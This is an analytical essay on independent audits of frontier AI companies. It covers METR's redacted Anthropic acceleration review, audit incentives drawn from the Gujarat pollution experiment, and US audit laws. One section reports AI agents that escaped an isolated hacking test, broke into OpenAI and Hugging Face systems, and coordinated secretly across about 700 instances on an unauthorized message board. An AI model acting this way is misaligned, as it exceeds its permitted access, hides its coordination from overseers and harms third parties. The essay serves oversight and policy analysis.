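Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, gaining about as much in the past year as they had in two years before. The figure was lower when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier rate of progress or other developers tune their models more to benchmarks. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

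Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR share its main conclusions but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

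Some of the conclusions don't depend on the missing evidence. Every estimate in the table above is greater than 1, so the published figures support at least some acceleration. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the original index, so outsiders can make a similar calculation for models that companies have released. The 80 percent figure is much harder to check, because outsiders have little to rely on except METR's reputation.

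METR's table of missing evidence keeps readers from mistaking the remaining evidence for the whole, as they might if a company could quietly remove whatever it disliked. The table shows what sort of evidence is missing, but not how strong it is. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

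The direction of the result is little help in judging whether Anthropic influenced it. The result looks unwelcome to Anthropic because, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR was still at work when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

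METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a review of an earlier risk report, published in May, METR (2026) was harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

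### The case for redaction

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is stronger here than it would be for most assessments, because METR was asking what makes Anthropic's research go faster. Some of the best evidence probably described effective methods that rivals could copy. Publishing those methods would have sped up the whole industry at a time when Amodei was asking it to slow down.

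How much a company needs to hide seems to depend heavily on what is being assessed. For its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. Apart from cases noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, so companies can sometimes allow a fairly complete public report.

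The same fact can be both a company secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In those cases, the company decides what to redact.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted report but give the full version to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions in METR's report. On December 4 the company declined to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White (2026) accepted in her reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to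 assess.

The refusal is easier to defend than a refusal to a regulator would be, because a committee of politicians is less suited to keeping technical secrets. But White's letter also mentions Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests the company's models. Anthropic could let the Institute read the full report and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This would give readers a second assessor's opinion without revealing anything new to rivals.

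### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Outside assessors had much less time and freedom when they investigated OpenAI's most serious known incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI writes that it did not intend any of this, and that the models were trying to solve the test.

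OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. The agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days. About 700 of them took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but together they achieved things that none could have done alone.

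This was the only outside investigation, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* lists its limits:

- The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices.
- They worked on seven questions agreed with OpenAI in advance.
- They could not query the main model involved.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

Three people working for six days is 18 working days. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 140 working days, and the question it addressed did not involve the records of 700 agents.

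The most serious limit was probably that the investigators could not query the model. Records show what the agents did and wrote, but finding out why they did it requires changing something and running the model again. For example, an investigator could remove the message board and see whether single agents still tried to break out, or add a plain instruction to stay inside the test environment and count how many obeyed. Without such experiments, the investigators had to rely on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out important influences.

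The agreed questions concerned the agents' behavior, while OpenAI itself wrote the detailed account of its own security and response. In that account, OpenAI acknowledges that agents had already used internal software called Artifactory to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. An outsider who could choose her own questions would probably have asked whether somebody at OpenAI should have acted on those signs.

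A narrow scope has some advantages. Three people cannot investigate a whole company in six days, and agreed questions let the company prepare the right records before they arrive. Other developers need to protect themselves from similar attacks, and a quick report on a few questions may help them more than a thorough one a year later. OpenAI also had reason to be careful about who could run a model that had just broken into another company. These reasons justify a short first investigation, but it should not be the only one.

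OpenAI was in a strong position to set the terms because it let the investigators in voluntarily. Even California's SB 53 did not require it to report the breach. The law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside a test.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most assessors outside this small group work for money, and the company they assess usually chooses and pays them. This gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Without lying, she can pick an easier test, give the company the benefit of the doubt or leave a problem for next year. A company that gets a bad report can hire someone else, and other potential clients will hear about it.

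The best-known experiment on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its most polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They divided 473 factories at random. In the control group, 240 factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the rules changed in several ways over two years:

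- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers measured some of the factories again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When engineers measured the same factories, 59 percent exceeded it. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a factory met the standard when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from the rules rather than from who took the job.

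Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. Presumably, factories had little reason to clean up while they could count on a favorable report.

The experiment is strong evidence that even officially approved auditors will mislead a regulator if the companies they audit choose and pay them. But it does not show which change mattered most, because the factories got nearly all of the changes together. A law that changed only who pays the auditor might achieve much less.

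### How far the result applies to AI

The result applies most directly to assessors who depend on fees from many clients, such as the firms that audit hiring tools in New York. A city agency could assign those auditors at random and pay them from a fund that every employer contributes to. It could also give some of the same records to a second auditor and compare the two auditors' findings.

This system is harder to copy for leading AI developers. Random assignment requires many auditors who can do the same job, and only a handful of organizations can assess the most advanced models. A second engineer can measure a chimney again the following week, but a second AI assessor would first need access to the developer's confidential data. Catastrophic risk also has no numerical limit like the one in Gujarat, which allowed engineers to show that a report was false. If METR judges a risk to be low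 and another assessor judges it to be moderate, a regulator can't use a measurement to decide which of them deserves a bonus.

METR has removed one of the incentives by refusing payment and relying on donations. However, it says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. More importantly, its work depends on companies giving it access. A company that disliked its reports could decline to renew the arrangement, much as a factory in Gujarat could hire another auditor.

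In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that this and other problems make METR incapable of checking the company. The essay's main objections are that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

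The objection about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them. The objection about social ties is correct as a matter of rules, but the remedy is less clear. People who understand the most advanced models have mostly worked with one another, and an assessor with no connections to the field might not know what to look for. METR has so far published criticisms despite its ties, but that doesn't show what it would do if a finding threatened its whole relationship with a company.

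Anthropic has started to set out its own criteria. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it has a general interest in those clients believing that the models are safe. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

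### The White House accord and Illinois's SB 315

The US government has asked developers to accept outside assessment but has not defined what makes an assessor independent. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which Anthropic and other companies signed, developers should monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee should oversee the findings and the response to them.

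Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't establish who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could comply by commissioning a thorough investigation, and another by commissioning a narrow test from a firm that had helped design the controls. She wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to outside review of their work.

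Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would profit from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real. She also points out that technical evaluators, who understand models, and professional auditors, who understand controls and evidence, are not automatically qualified to do each other's work. This applies to nearly everyone in this market.

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards. They would standardize the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its standards would be approved by the government, and it could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. The nonprofit could also examine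 the confidential evidence behind a sample of reports, a check roughly similar to the engineers' second measurements in Gujarat.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress the same month, proposes nationwide audit requirements. A legal duty partly answers Gyges's complaint about authority, since a developer can't end outside scrutiny by dismissing its assessors. But Gujarat's factories also had a legal duty to be audited, and most of those that broke the limit still got a favorable report. How much Illinois's audits reveal will depend a good deal on who picks the auditor, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work.

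Legislators have other approaches to choose from. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, surveys recent proposals in the United States in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) and describes several possible designs in a companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Some proposals would let private organizations certify models against specific requirements. Others would create a single testing body, or have a government agency approve systems before their release. A single body would stop companies from shopping for a lenient assessor, but it would also lose one of the benefits the Center expects from outside assessment, which is that people with different expertise notice different risks.

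However assessment is designed, the Center wants it to cover the most important ways a system could cause harm, including the harms that affect people most, and to protect the public more than it protects AI companies. It says New York's law on hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. It also warns that these conditions are hard to meet because experts disagree about which risks matter most, tests often fail to measure what their designers intended, and developers can't foresee every use of a model.

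The embedded assessments announced so far could fail the condition about the harms that affect people most. They deal largely with deception, dangerous abilities and loss of control, which could be catastrophic but are not what most users worry about day to day. A hospital might read that METR has assessed the model underneath its agent and take this as a general endorsement. In its November report, METR carefully estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but the report was not meant to measure how often one of them will give a patient the wrong advice.
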